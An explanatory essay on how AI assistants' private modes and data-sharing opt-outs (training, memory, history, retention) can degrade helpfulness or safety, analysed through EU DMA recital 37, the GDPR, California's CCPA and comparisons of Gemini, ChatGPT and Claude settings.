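# Designing AI services that stay as helpful and safe for people who refuse data sharing

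## What people refuse, and how refusal can change the service

The companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude store people's conversations, draw on them for later answers, have staff read some of them and train new models on them. People can refuse many of these uses. An assistant's default mode is the service for someone who has refused nothing, and a private mode is any version in which the person has refused at least one use. Some refusals change only what happens to the data. Others leave the person with weaker answers or less protection, often because of how the provider built the service.

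For example, someone with chronic kidney disease asks an AI assistant whether it is all right to take ibuprofen every day for two weeks for a sore knee, but doesn't mention the disease. Ibuprofen can seriously damage kidneys that already work poorly. The person told the assistant about the disease months ago, while planning meals.

In default mode, the service can give the model the question and a note from the earlier conversation, so the answer can begin with the kidneys. Software checks the exchange for signs of danger, the service saves the conversation to the person's history, and the provider may later train on it.

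Suppose the person asks in a temporary chat instead, which stays out of the history and isn't used for training. The same large model answers from the same servers, but it may not have the note. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user chooses before the first message whether the chat can use existing memories. If the user chooses not to allow this, the model has only the question and the provider's standing instructions, so it has to answer as it would for a stranger. OpenAI may still keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

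When a model runs on the person's own phone (on-device inference), the question never leaves the phone. No company can check the exchange or learn from it, and the model is much smaller. But the phone may hold a letter from the kidney clinic, and an assistant with access to it would have more relevant information than the temporary chat had. In any of these settings, the person could add "I have kidney disease", or the model could ask. Either is easy, but the person has to realise that the kidneys matter here, or the model has to identify that they do.

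### What the system has to work with

A language model generates text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from patterns in the large body of text used to train it. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide for the US Congress, gives roughly this definition. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Chatting does not change the parameters, so telling an assistant about a kidney disease does not store that information in the model. If the disease comes up in a later conversation, the service has included that information in the model's input again.

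Refusing data sharing can change the service by changing the prompt. In everyday speech the prompt is whatever the user types, but the model also receives the conversation so far, a system prompt, and perhaps files, emails or notes from earlier conversations. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the system prompt as overarching instructions that come before any conversation starts. Memory here means information from earlier conversations that the assistant can use in later ones, and the model receives it as more text in the prompt.

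A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI model that scans conversations for one kind of problem. Anthropic runs one that looks for signs of suicide and self-harm. When it finds them, a banner appears with ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional. Other classifiers look for misuse, such as attempts to produce spam or malware, and can trigger extra instructions to the main model or stop its answer. These classifiers check text as it passes through, so the text doesn't have to be stored afterwards for the check to work.

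A log is what the provider keeps after a request. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* uses the term "log data" narrowly, for technical details such as the internet address, the browser and the time of the request. Engineers often use "log" more broadly, for any record of a request, including the text of the question and the answer. The broader sense is useful here because a provider can look back over several conversations if it has logged their text, but mostly can't with only times and addresses.

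### The data permissions

A data permission is one specific use of a person's data that they can allow or refuse. For AI assistants the main ones are:

- saving history: the provider keeps conversations so that the person can reopen them;
- memory: the assistant uses information from earlier conversations in later ones;
- training: the provider uses conversations to build or improve its models;
- human review: employees or contractors read some conversations;
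- connected apps: the assistant can reach the person's email, files, calendar or other services;
- retention for safety monitoring: the provider keeps a copy for a limited time to look for danger or misuse;
- processing off the device: the text leaves the person's phone or computer at all.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers, uses several of the same headings, including training, retention, human review and personalisation. Not every provider lets people refuse every item. Companies are least willing to let people refuse retention for safety, such as the 30-day copy of a temporary chat.

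Refusing one use of data does not have to mean refusing others. A ChatGPT user can turn off training and keep the whole chat history, and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes memory and training as separate settings. Anthropic does not train on the raw content of connected apps, even for people who let it train on their chats, unless they copy that content into the conversation. Turning off training does not end storage. Under *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it, but may keep a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as violating the company's rules.

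The separation can also mislead people. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a memory the service made from it. A user who has refused training but clicks thumbs up on an answer may still hand over the entire conversation for training. Human review raises a different problem because it serves two purposes, and users may be able to refuse only one. Gemini users can stop reviewers from reading their future chats to improve the product, but Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* reserves the right to use human reviewers on those same chats to protect Google, its users and the public.

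Some refusals entail others. If the text never leaves the phone, the provider has nothing to store, review or train on. If the provider keeps no copy after answering, it cannot offer a saved history or build a memory on its own servers. The dependence runs only one way. Refusing training gives a provider no technical reason to withhold memory, and refusing memory gives it no reason to train on the chats or to stop checking them for danger. A single switch that controls several permissions is a design choice.

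### Helpfulness and two kinds of safety

Helpfulness is how well the answer meets the person's needs, which depends on whether it is correct, complete enough and suited to their situation. Safety is harder to define because the word covers two aims.

One aim is to keep the assistant from helping anyone harm other people. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives malicious code, fraudulent content and plans for harmful activities as typical cases. The other aim is to keep the assistant from harming the person using it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) calls this "user welfare safety" and defines it as the degree to which advice is safe for an individual who acts on it, given that individual's circumstances and vulnerabilities. The harm may be financial, psychological or physical. For example, telling a user that they can take ibuprofen with food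 may be harmless for a healthy adult but could put someone with kidney disease in hospital.

Designers of private modes can count on some users to cooperate, but not others. Someone who wants help with a fraud has a reason to pick whichever mode leaves the fewest traces and won't volunteer incriminating facts. Someone asking which painkiller to take for a sore knee wants to be protected and would almost certainly mention kidney disease if asked. So a service can recover much of the information it needs to protect users by asking them, but asking reveals very little about users who mean to harm others. People in a crisis fall somewhere in between, since they may need protection and still hide what is wrong.

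Making a service safer can also make it less helpful. A private mode that answered every medical question with advice to see a doctor would rarely harm anyone, but it would be close to useless. The designs that follow therefore aim for parity, which means that the private mode is as helpful and as safe as the default mode, within a margin the provider states beforehand. Parity has to hold separately for helpfulness and for each kind of safety, because a gain in one can hide a loss in another.

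### Five routes from refusal to a different service

Refusing to share data can change the service a person gets. The prompt may contain less context, there may be less monitoring across conversations, the person may get a different or smaller model, and some features may be missing. Training data may also under-represent people who refuse.

The ibuprofen case depends on context, because the service can't use anything it leaves out of the prompt, whether that is a memory, an email from a connected app or the earlier part of a long conversation. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tests whether models adapt their answers to a particular user's safety needs, and the test assumes that the model already has a profile of that user. The paper suggests that a model without a profile could infer one from earlier chats, but it can't do this for a person who refuses memory. Even within one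 conversation, some context can be lost. When a Gemini user turns off the setting that saves activity, Google uses the last 24 hours of the chat as context for its answers, so the beginning of a conversation that lasts several days may be left out. The effect on helpfulness is often mild, as when someone has to explain their job or diet again, but it is serious when the missing fact is one the person would not think to mention.

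Monitoring across conversations matters because some dangers can't be seen in any single one. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing a web page or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and a single request looks the same either way. The same problem arises with people at risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how one conversation may contain subtle signs of harmful intent, and a later one a request that looks harmless on its own. OpenAI addresses this with safety context, which is limited information from earlier conversations used only to recognise serious danger. This still works for users who turn memory off, so losing memory need not mean losing this protection. Users lose it when the provider keeps nothing at all or never receives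 the conversation. A classifier can still check the conversation in progress, but it has no earlier conversations to compare it with.

When someone refuses to share data, their question may also go to a different model, either because of a physical limit or because of a provider's rule. Keeping the data on a phone requires a model small enough for the phone's limited memory and battery; the examples of small language models that USCC lists have between one and four billion parameters. Provider rules can affect organisations that buy access to Claude under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, generally requires these organisations to accept 30 days of retention before they can use the company's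 most capable models, though some are exempt. Anthropic's reason is that certain kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. Even if that reason is good, the provider chose to impose the condition, so it is not an unavoidable difference, meaning a loss that follows directly from not having the data.

The same distinction applies to missing features. A private mode cannot offer a searchable history, because nobody can reopen a conversation that the service did not save. It is less obvious why an assistant should need a saved history to read an email that arrived this morning. Yet Gemini users who turn off saved activity currently lose the connection to Google Workspace, the company's email and document services, while connections to the phone's calling and messaging apps keep working on Android. They also lose the remote browser that Gemini can use to carry out tasks. There may be an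 engineering reason for losing the browser, since a task that runs for hours has to store its progress somewhere, but storing that progress does not require permission to train on it.

These four changes can affect a person in the first conversation after they refuse. Withholding training data has a slower effect, and it falls on groups. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that training on users' conversations helps models become more accurate and improves their general capabilities and safety. If the people who refuse ask much the same things as other users, losing their data makes little difference. But if they more often have a stigmatised illness, for example, or write in a language that few other users share, the provider collects fewer examples of what such people ask and where the model fails them, and later models may serve them worse.

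One person's refusal has almost no effect on that person's own answers, because everyone who uses a given model is served by the same parameters. A patient who allows training but has the same rare illness as many who refuse will get the same poor answers as they do, while someone who refuses but resembles the majority will lose nothing. Refusal also takes time to have an effect. When a Claude user turns training off, Anthropic stops using their chats for future training, but the data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way. To find the effect of refusal, a provider therefore has to compare groups of users over successive versions of the model, because comparing one person's answers before and after they refuse would miss it.

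## Deciding which differences between users are acceptable

Every private mode will differ from the default mode somewhere, so a designer needs a way to decide which differences to accept before building anything. Recital 37 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Union's law on the largest digital platforms, contains a usable rule, written shortly before AI chatbots reached the mass market. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces this explanatory, non-binding paragraph as *Recital DMA 37*. Under it, a company may offer people who refuse consent a less personalised service, but that service should not be different or worse unless that is "a direct consequence" of the company being unable to process their data.

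A loss of function is acceptable only if it results from the user's refusal to share data. If a user doesn't let the assistant remember past conversations, it can't recall the kidney disease they mentioned in the spring. But the refusal doesn't explain why the assistant would stop opening that user's PDF files, because opening a file requires nothing from earlier conversations. When the company asks for consent, it should tell people which losses will result from refusing.

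### Whom the DMA binds

Recital 37 explains Article 5(2), which binds only "gatekeepers": companies that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. At the end of 2025 the European Commission counted seven of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft), with 23 "core platform services" such as search engines, social networks and app stores. Without a person's valid consent, a gatekeeper may not:

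- use data about that person's activity on other companies' sites and apps, where those rely on its platform, to provide online advertising;
- combine data from a core platform service with data from its other services or from third parties;
- use data from a core platform service in another service that it provides separately, or the reverse;
- sign the person in to its other services in order to combine their data.

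Consent is valid only if the person could have chosen a less personalised but equivalent service. If the person refuses, the gatekeeper has to wait a year before asking again for consent for the same purpose.

No AI assistant is currently a core platform service under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA's list of service types includes "virtual assistants", but according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) for the first DMA review, the Commission is still only monitoring whether some AI services belong in that category. OpenAI and Anthropic are not gatekeepers. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. As Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, this designation brings duties such as risk assessments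 and independent audits for ChatGPT's search function. It does not bring the DMA's duty to offer an equivalent service.

Article 5(2) can still apply to an assistant indirectly. Google Search is a core platform service, so Google would need consent to combine a person's search history with their Gemini chats, even though Gemini has not been designated. But according to draft joint guidelines that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Commission issued in October 2025, the article does not cover data that a service collects from its own dealings with a person and doesn't combine with data from elsewhere. Article 5(2) therefore probably doesn't cover a chatbot's memory of its own conversations, or training the chatbot on them, even if a gatekeeper runs it. For most of the permissions that an assistant's users can refuse, designers can borrow recital 37 as a standard, but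 no regulator will enforce it.

### What counts as equivalent

Under the draft guidelines, the alternative should match the service for consenting users in "performance, experience and conditions of access", with no functions removed. For an AI assistant, performance would include the quality and speed of the answers, experience would include the features on offer, and conditions of access would include the price. The draft also treats personalising content, personalising advertisements and developing the service as separate purposes, and a gatekeeper needs separate consent for each one it combines data for. Under that approach, a single "improve my experience" button covering both memory and training would fail.

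No final version of the draft guidelines appears to have come out by early December. The European Commission (2026) announced in March that it expected to adopt them in the last quarter of the year, and a spokesperson told Agence Europe much the same in May (*European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR*, 2026).

A similar document, easily confused with that one, is final. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) cover the Digital Services Act, including the recommender systems that decide which posts or videos people see. When someone picks the option that does not rely on profiling, the platform should stop collecting data to profile them. Designers of AI assistants should adopt the same condition, since otherwise the easiest way to make a private mode as good as the default would be to keep collecting the data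 users refused to share.

### Free consent under the GDPR

Unlike the DMA, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers ordinary companies as well as gatekeepers, including AI developers that serve people in Europe. Where a company relies on consent, people must give it freely. Under Article 7(4), anyone judging this must take utmost account of whether the company made a service conditional on consent to processing that the service doesn't need. Under recital 42, consent is not free if people have no genuine choice or can't refuse "without detriment".

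Suppose a provider offers memory only to users who also allow training. Memory works without training, so making it conditional on consent to training may invalidate that consent. The draft joint guidelines give deception, coercion and significant negative consequences as examples of detriment, and the company must demonstrate that people can refuse without detriment. The company's market position also matters, because people who see no realistic alternative to a service may not be free to refuse its terms.

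A provider can avoid this test by not relying on consent. The GDPR also lets a company process personal data that it needs for its "legitimate interests", unless people's own interests and rights outweigh them. A provider that trains on this basis and offers an opt-out does not ask for consent, so Article 7(4) does not directly govern how it treats users who opt out. Other rules still protect those users, including the GDPR's general requirement of fairness, but none is as specific as recital 37.

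### California's exception for the value of data

Section 1798.125 of the California Civil Code, from the *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2023), prohibits a business from discriminating against consumers because they exercised their rights under the act. Discrimination includes refusing them service, charging them more, providing "a different level or quality" of service, and suggesting that they will get worse service.

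But the section has a broad exception that lets a business charge a different price or provide a different quality if the difference is "reasonably related" to what the consumer's data is worth to the business. Recital 37 has no such exception. Suppose a provider can show that an average subscriber's chats are worth $2 a month to it. In California it could argue for charging people who withhold their chats $2 a month more. Recital 37 doesn't support a surcharge, because the assistant doesn't need the chats to answer. Even in California, the provider would struggle to justify keeping its best model from these people, since access to it could be worth far more than $2 a month to them.

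The section may not protect someone who turns off training. It covers "rights under this title", which include the rights to see, correct and delete personal information, to stop a business from selling or sharing it, and to limit some uses of sensitive information. The section would apply if a provider gave users worse answers because they had asked it to delete their data. But if a company voluntarily lets users stop it from training its own models on their chats, that choice is not obviously one of these rights. A user might argue that training on chats about their health is a use of sensitive information that they have a right to limit. No court or regulator seems to have settled the question, so a designer shouldn't count on the section to require equal treatment or to excuse unequal treatment.

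### The Meta decision

On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaching Article 5(2), as SCL reported in *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). From November 2023, people in the EU who used Facebook or Instagram had to either let Meta use their personal data for personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription for a version without advertisements. Neither option suited people who were content to see advertisements but wanted Meta to use less of their data. The draft joint guidelines also record the finding that if consenting users get the service free, people who refuse should in principle get the alternative free as well.

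The decision covers only March to November 2024. In November 2024 Meta added a free version with less personalised advertisements, which the Commission was still assessing when it issued the fine (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). The Commission did not rule out that Meta was still breaking the law (Barczentewicz, *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?*). Meta appealed. It also agreed to a further change, which the European Commission (2025) announced in December 2025. Since January 2026 Meta has let people choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The paid version remains available.

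In its compliance report, Meta (2026) calls the changes to its consent model "mandated" and defends personalised advertising as hugely beneficial to users and advertisers. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that the new model is still unlawful because Meta collects so much data and because the wording and design of its screens steer people towards consent. BEUC wants the Commission to impose periodic penalty payments.

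In *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta*, Barczentewicz objects to the Commission's position on price because Article 5(2) contains no explicit requirement for a free alternative and recital 37 concerns quality, not payment. In an earlier case about Meta and the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice accepted an equivalent alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The objection has some force as a reading of the text, and it applies equally to the draft guidelines, which repeat the Commission's position. But a designer who wants people to be able to refuse still has to consider price, because some people may not be able to afford the private mode.

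### Why the standard should apply more widely

These laws let most AI assistants treat people differently if they refuse data sharing, so the case for equal treatment rests mainly on fairness. One argument is that privacy should not depend on money or technical skill. A wealthy person can buy a computer powerful enough to run a large model at home, and a skilled one can set it up. A company with a legal department can negotiate zero data retention. If the ordinary private mode works poorly, people with none of these advantages have to choose between getting good advice and keeping something like an illness private.

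Another argument is that the people with the most to fear from disclosure may also be the most likely to refuse data sharing. Someone planning to leave a violent partner who knows their password has a strong reason not to keep a history. So does a worker without immigration papers who asks about unpaid wages. A wrong answer could seriously harm either of them, and a weak private mode would give people like them a larger share of the wrong answers. This is a conjecture about who refuses, and a provider should check it against its own users as far as it can without profiling them.

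The evidence on how many people refuse is better. According to the Commission's staff document, more than 45% of users at some gatekeepers withhold consent to having their data combined, and in some situations up to 90% do. These figures come from large platforms generally, not chatbots, and the Commission warns that the design of a consent screen can strongly affect how many people refuse. They still suggest that refusal can be ordinary, so a provider that treats its private mode as a niche product could give most of its users the worse service.

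### The case for treating contributors better

The most practical objection is that data funds free services. Advertisers pay more for advertisements they can target at particular people, so users who refuse data sharing bring in less money. Barczentewicz thinks the Commission has been strikingly willing to ignore the economic harm that enforcement causes gatekeepers. The objection is serious where a provider depends on targeted advertising, but the provider could still show advertisements based on the current page or question, or charge everyone the same fee. It is much weaker for most permissions in an AI assistant, because a provider loses no advertising revenue when someone turns off training.

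Industry has also objected to any such regulation of AI services. In the Commission's consultation on AI, gatekeepers and their allies urged caution, arguing that competition among AI services is strong, and several respondents thought the services too new to regulate. Competition helps people who dislike one provider's private mode only if another provider offers a good one and users can tell. Someone who gets a confident but incomplete answer about ibuprofen in private mode usually can't tell that the default mode would have mentioned their kidneys.

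A different objection is that people who contribute data deserve something in return. California's law explicitly allows businesses to pay for personal information, as long as people opt in and the incentive is not coercive. But rewarding contributors also penalizes everyone else. If the normal price is $20 and contributors pay $18, people who refuse pay $2 more. A small discount will persuade few people to contribute, while a large one will persuade poor people first, so their privacy again depends on their income. A discount is still a better reward than higher-quality answers, because it doesn't affect the answers and users can see exactly how much more they pay if they refuse.

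The free-rider argument is harder to answer. People who refuse training use models that other people's conversations helped to improve, but don't contribute their own. If nearly everyone refused, providers would learn less about where their models fail, and everyone's answers might get worse. This worry is realistic because refusal rates are as high as 90% in some settings.

People who refuse data sharing benefit from data that others contributed, but this does not justify giving them worse answers. Their use of a model takes nothing from the contributors, one person's chats make almost no difference to the model, and many of those who refuse already pay a subscription. Worse service would yield more training data only by pressuring people to consent, and consent given under that pressure is not free. Similarly, patients who decline to join a clinical trial still benefit from drugs that earlier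 volunteers helped to test, and medical ethics does not allow doctors to give them worse care for declining. The free-rider argument supports explaining why the data is useful, asking for it politely and perhaps paying for it.

### A three-way test

Recital 37 separates losses that follow from missing data from losses that don't. An AI assistant also needs a category for safety, because some restrictions on people who refuse may protect them or others. For each difference between the private mode and the default mode, the designer should write down what the user refused, what they lose and which step in the system needs the missing data. The difference then falls into one of three categories:

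- Unavoidable difference: the loss would remain even if the provider made the best reasonable use of the data it may still process. The provider can accept it, but should explain it before the user chooses.
- Difference justified by safety: the provider could remove the difference, but doing so would expose someone to a serious harm that no less restrictive measure would prevent.
- Avoidable difference: any other loss, including one that the provider imposes to raise revenue, save engineering work or encourage consent. The provider should remove it.

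Providers will be tempted to use safety as an excuse, so they should carry the burden of proof. Article 6(4) of the DMA offers a precedent. A gatekeeper may restrict other companies' apps to protect a device, but it has to show that the restriction is necessary and that nothing less restrictive would work. Under the draft joint guidelines, a gatekeeper may combine data without consent where a law requires it, for instance to detect fraud, or, "only in very limited scenarios", to protect someone's vital interests. It also has to prevent reuse of the data for other purposes, for example by storing it separately. An AI provider that cites safety should meet the same conditions by naming the harm, showing that the restriction reduces it, explaining why a narrower one would fail, and keeping any extra data out of training and advertising.

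Many cases are easy once the designer has identified the step that needs the data.

| What the user refuses | What they lose | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved history | Searching old conversations | Unavoidable | There are no saved conversations to search |
| Training | Memory of earlier conversations | Avoidable | Memory adds text to the prompt and requires no training |
| Training | Access to the strongest model | Avoidable | The model can answer without learning from the user |
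| Storage after the answer | A helpline banner when they mention suicide | Avoidable | A classifier can check the text as it passes through |
| Personalised advertising | Free access that other users keep | Avoidable | The service can still run, though it may earn less |
| Processing off the device | The largest models | Unavoidable | The phone cannot hold them |

Even when some difference is unavoidable, it should be no larger than the constraint requires. A phone's limited memory explains why an on-device model is smaller than the one in a data centre, but not why a provider would ship a two-year-old small model when a better one fits on the same phone.

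The ibuprofen example also has an unavoidable part and an avoidable part. If the user has refused memory, the assistant can't know about the kidney disease in advance. But it can still ask about kidney disease or warn that the drug is dangerous for people who have it, so an answer that ignores kidneys is avoidable. The designer should therefore try to repair the loss first, then apply the test to whatever difference remains. Gemini users who turn off saved activity lose connected features, and most of those losses look avoidable too.

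A provider's treatment of new users who have refused nothing is a useful comparison, because it has no history for them either. Suppose a provider blocks all questions about drug doses in temporary chats, saying the model can't check the user's medical background. If it answers the same questions for people who signed up that morning, missing history can't be the real reason, and the restriction is avoidable. The comparison works for any claim that an assistant needs a user's history to be safe. It can't settle whether a provider may require data retention for access to its most capable models, because the provider keeps a new user's conversations from the first message. That requirement has to pass the safety test on evidence about misuse that only shows up across many requests.

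## Separating data permissions from product features

Many avoidable differences in service between people who share data and people who refuse come from settings that combine separate permissions. If one switch controls both training and history, someone who refuses training also loses their history, even though displaying an old chat requires no training. A provider can prevent this by giving each permission its own switch and making each feature depend only on permission for the data it uses. Google's Gemini used one switch for both training and history until November 2026.

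### Gemini's Keep Activity setting

Gemini's Keep Activity setting was a single switch, on by default for adults with personal accounts. While it was on, Google saved people's chats, trained models on them and had reviewers read some of them. Turning it off stopped the training, unless the person sent feedback, but it also ended lasting chat history and disconnected most of the apps Gemini could use. A Google help page listed Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Maps, Photos, YouTube and Spotify among the disconnected apps. Phone calls, messages and a few utilities kept working.

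Suppose the person with kidney disease has a letter from the clinic in Gmail. With Keep Activity on, Gemini could find the letter before answering a question about ibuprofen. If the person turned the setting off to stop Google from training on their medical questions, Gemini could no longer open their email. It would then lack the information about their kidney disease that it needs to answer safely.

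Missing data doesn't explain this loss. Even with Keep Activity off, Google kept a copy of every chat for 72 hours, which is long enough to read an email and answer a question about it.

The apps had a second link to training. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, Google does not train directly on a person's Gmail inbox, but when Keep Activity is on, it does train on the summaries and excerpts that Gemini makes while answering. The summary of a short email may contain the whole email. Turning off Keep Activity would have stopped this, but it also disconnected Gmail. Temporary chats couldn't use connected apps either, Android Authority reported in 2025. People therefore couldn't let Gemini read an email without also letting Google train on what Gemini took from it.

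A bundle like this produces consent that people don't mean to give. In TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats*, the journalist Graham Barlow describes seeing a warning about human review and going to the settings to stop the review. After learning that this would end long-term history, Barlow left the setting on and accepted both review and training. In Google's statistics, Barlow would look like a willing contributor. A paying subscriber made the same complaint in *Feature Request*, on Google's developer forum, and asked for a way to turn off training without losing history.

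It is less clear whether memory depended on Keep Activity. Google once stated in its privacy notice that the setting had to be on for memory to work. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, Google removed the statement on 30 April 2026. But in August Google still said that memory drew on the chats in a person's saved activity, which never included chats held with Keep Activity off. The formal condition was gone, but memory still had no new chats to use if someone turned off saving. Part of that dependence is unavoidable, because a service can't recall a conversation it didn't keep. But it could still keep a single fact that the user asked it to remember, and Gemini already stores instructions that users write for it.

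### What Google changed in November 2026

In mid-November 2026 Google announced separate settings for history and training, so people can keep their Gemini chats without letting Google train on them. The change was due to reach users worldwide over the following weeks, so some may still see the old setting. On 30 November Google announced a similar control that lets people keep their Search, Maps and Shopping history while opting out of AI training (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026).

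Accounts of the new defaults differ. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reports that history and training are both off by default. A Ukrainian report, *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* (Сизов, 2026), says this applies only to people who had already turned Keep Activity off, and that history stays on for everyone else. The narrower version is more plausible, since otherwise Google would be switching off history for most of its users. If it is right, Google carried earlier refusals over to the new settings, as any provider should when it splits one setting into two. People who had turned Keep Activity off only to refuse training now have to turn history back on themselves.

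The same update also weakened another way to refuse data sharing. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* that Google will now keep temporary chats and chats made with history off for around two months, about 20 times as long as before. Google gives three reasons for keeping them: answering the user, handling feedback, and safety, both its own and other people's. Human reviewers assist with this work. The company declined to comment on why it needed longer and pointed to its blog post, which mentions that AI systems are getting smarter.

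Google doesn't need to keep these chats for two months to respond to the user, because until the change Gemini used only the last 24 hours of such a chat as context. Nor does it need to keep them all to handle feedback, because it could keep only the chats that people send feedback about. The remaining reason is safety, and a longer record may well help catch misuse that builds up slowly, but Google would still have to show that a shorter period would fail. OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep comparable chats for 30 days.

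It is also unclear whether Gmail and the other apps will stay connected for people who turn history off. In the parts of the announcement that Dellinger quotes, Google promises separate control over training but doesn't mention connected apps. If the apps now depend on history instead of Keep Activity, people who refuse only training will get them back, but those who refuse storage will still lose them for no good reason.

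| What a Gemini user refuses | What they lose | Copy kept | Unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, under Keep Activity | Lasting history, Gmail, Maps, Photos and most other apps | 72 hours | No |
| Training, under the new setting | No announced loss | As long as the saved history, 18 months by default | No loss to justify |
| Saved history, under the new setting | Reopening old chats, and memory of new ones | About two months | Yes, apart from facts the user asks Gemini to remember |
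| Saved history, under the new setting | Possibly Gmail and other apps | About two months | No |
| History, memory and training, in a temporary chat | Connected apps and Gems (customised versions of Gemini), as of 2025 | 72 hours before the change, about two months after it | No |

These periods have exceptions. When human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, separated from the person's account. Deleting the original chat does not delete this copy.

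### ChatGPT's separate controls

OpenAI once bundled these permissions too. In April 2023 it introduced a control that turned off chat history and training together, so people who refused training could not reopen new conversations later. About a year later OpenAI separated the two. ChatGPT users can now turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" and keep their saved chats, as Barlow found when comparing the two products. This shows that OpenAI can offer chat history without training on users' conversations.

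A temporary chat in ChatGPT can run with or without existing memories, as in the ibuprofen example. OpenAI calls the two versions personalised and unpersonalised, and neither creates new memories. The personalised version suits someone who wants ChatGPT to take their kidney disease into account but doesn't want a record of today's question. The unpersonalised version suits someone asking for a friend, because ChatGPT won't apply the user's medical history to somebody else.

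But according to OpenAI, the unpersonalised version removes plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, and custom instructions, which are standing requests such as "use metric units", as well as memory. Neither plugins nor custom instructions need memories of earlier conversations. Users can't switch versions once the chat has started, so if they find they need a plugin halfway through, they have to start again.

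Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular chat, which then follows the account's settings for memory and training. Suppose someone starts a temporary chat to keep a medical question out of training, receives a list of painkillers to avoid, and saves the chat to find the list again. If training is on for the account, the conversation can now be used for training, even though the person asked only to store it. OpenAI could keep applying the original refusal to the saved chat, or ask about training separately when the person saves it.

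| What a ChatGPT user refuses | What they lose | Copy kept | Unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No feature | As long as the chat stays in the history | No loss to justify |
| Memory | Answers that draw on earlier chats | As for any saved chat | Yes |
| History and training, in a personalised temporary chat | Reopening the chat, and new memories from it | Up to 30 days | Yes |
| Personalisation as well, in an unpersonalised temporary chat | Existing memories | Up to 30 days | Yes |
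| Personalisation as well, in an unpersonalised temporary chat | Custom instructions and plugins | Up to 30 days | No |

OpenAI's safety context stays on in both kinds of temporary chat. The 30-day limit applies only to OpenAI's own copy. If a customised version of ChatGPT sends data to another company during a temporary chat, that company may keep it longer and use it for other purposes.

### Claude's incognito chats and training choice

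Claude has an account-wide choice about training and an incognito mode for single conversations. Anthropic introduced the training choice for its consumer plans in August 2025. Before then, it did not train on consumer chats by default. Allowing training also extends the retention period from 30 days to up to five years, so refusing it reduces how much data the company holds.

An incognito chat with Claude stays out of history, memory and training. Anthropic keeps a copy for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats* page. Claude can still see the user's profile preferences, so a person who has written "I have chronic kidney disease" there should get incognito answers that take it into account, even without memory. ChatGPT's unpersonalised chat would leave out a similar note in custom instructions. But Claude's incognito chat has no option to ignore the profile, which someone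 asking on behalf of a friend might want.

Other losses are harder to justify. Users can't open an incognito chat inside a project, which groups related chats and documents, and in the newest version of the product Claude can't create files or run code in incognito chats. Claude doesn't need a saved history to make a spreadsheet from figures in the current chat. Anthropic may have a technical reason, such as where the code's working files are stored, but it already keeps a copy of the conversation for 30 days and could delete the working files sooner.

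Claude also lets people turn memory off for a single chat while keeping that chat in their history. This is the kind of separate switch that Gemini lacked, but its name could mislead. Claude won't use or add to memory in that chat, but it can still find the chat later when it searches past conversations. Someone who turned memory off to discuss an illness could see the illness come up again weeks later. The provider should explain this next to the switch or offer a separate control for search.

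| What a Claude user refuses | What they lose | Copy kept | Unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No announced loss | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | No loss to justify |
| Memory, for one chat | Claude's existing memory in that chat | As for any saved chat | Yes |
| History, memory and training, in an incognito chat | Reopening the chat, and use of memory | 30 days by default | Yes |
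| History, memory and training, in an incognito chat | Projects, and in the newest version creating files and running code | 30 days by default | No |

Companies use "incognito" to mean different things. Anthropic can read an incognito chat with Claude for as long as it keeps a copy, whereas Meta designed its Incognito Chat so that Meta can't read the conversation.

### Defaults and prompts

Separate switches help only if people can find and understand them, and most people never change a default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King and colleagues at Stanford, used California's privacy law as a framework to compare the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some appeared to keep chats indefinitely. The policies often left out essential information,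 so even a careful reader could not always tell what a company did. The study is based on what the companies wrote in 2025, so it can't show how their systems handled the data.

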